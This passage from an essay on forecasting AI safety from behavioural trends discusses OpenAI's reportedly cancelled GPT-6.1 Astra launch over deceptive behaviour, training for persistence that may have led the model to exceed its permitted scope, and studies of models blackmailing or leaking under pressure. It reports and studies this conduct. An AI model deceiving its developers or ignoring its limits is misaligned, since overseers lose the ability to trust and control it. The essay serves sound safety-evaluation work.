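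An outsider who extended the improvement OpenAI had claimed from one model to the next would have wrongly forecast that GPT-6.1 Astra would improve too. OpenAI made no such forecast in its launch documents. Someone who relied on the UK institute's tests would have been less surprised. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already cited those tests as strong evidence of misalignment.

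The cause is not yet known. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Training that rewards persistence may have made the model more willing to ignore limits.

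According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still plans to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and to reward the correct behaviour with more reinforcement learning. The company therefore seems to regard the deception as a problem with later training, which it can change between releases. That makes conduct harder to extrapolate than capability. The case also supports the optimists in one respect, since tests of the finished model caught the deception before the public used the model.

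### A mechanism that could be wrong

An emergent constraint is more credible if researchers propose the mechanism before they find the correlation. More capable AI models could plausibly behave better, because they better understand rules and the consequences of breaking them, or worse, because they are better at finding ways around them. The study of agents under pressure to meet targets uses the first mechanism to explain why some larger models are safer and the second to explain why others are not. Together, these explanations fit either result, so they cannot predict whether a more capable model will be safer.

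Ren and colleagues listed intuitive arguments for and against working on most of the safety areas they studied, and found that such arguments were poor predictors of the correlations they measured.

The trade-off that Jain described could become a proper mechanism because it can be tested. A developer could train two copies of a model and reward only one for finishing difficult tasks. If rewarding persistence weakens respect for limits, the rewarded copy should exceed its scope more often, and the difference should grow with the reward.

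AI researchers can run such experiments on the systems they want to forecast, while climate scientists can experiment only on models of the Earth. Anthropic's removal of the dataset that made its model more aware of tests came close to such an experiment, but other parts of the training changed too. Even a confirmed mechanism would hold only while developers used similar training methods.

### Practices that carry over

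Wang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before collecting each batch of data, then reported which parts came true. Because no outsider had timestamped their notes, they describe all their analyses as exploratory. A developer could go further by filing its predictions with an independent body before it tests a new model. Each prediction should include the test, the expected direction and a range.

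The Brier score can then measure the forecasts' accuracy. Suppose a developer had predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its scope less often than GPT-6 Astra. Press accounts imply that this prediction would have been wrong. The table shows the penalty for making it at different levels of confidence.

| Stated probability that the new model would do better | Penalty if it did worse |
|---|---|
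| 90% | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

It is hard to judge a forecaster's skill from one forecast, but a record of forecasts for a dozen model releases would show whether trends in behaviour predict better than chance.

Reporting every metric matters because researchers can usually choose among several. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models' R-Judge scores with their avoidance of blackmail and leaks, after adjusting for capability. The correlation was +0.41 when they scored R-Judge by how well models recognised safe actions, +0.19 when they weighted safe and unsafe actions equally, and −0.46 when they counted only the unsafe actions that models caught. Reporting only the first or only the last would have suggested a moderate relationship, positive in one case and negative in the other. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability,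 so that readers can tell whether it measures anything besides capability.

Developers should also publish results for the models they decide not to release. Leike mentions that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, which Anthropic mostly reduced before release. If a company releases only models that pass its safety bar, the trend across its released models partly reflects where it set the bar. Shelved models go missing from the record, just as failed searches for emergent constraints do. OpenAI could prevent this for GPT-6.1 Astra by publishing that model's scores on the tests it used for Sol and GPT-6 Astra.
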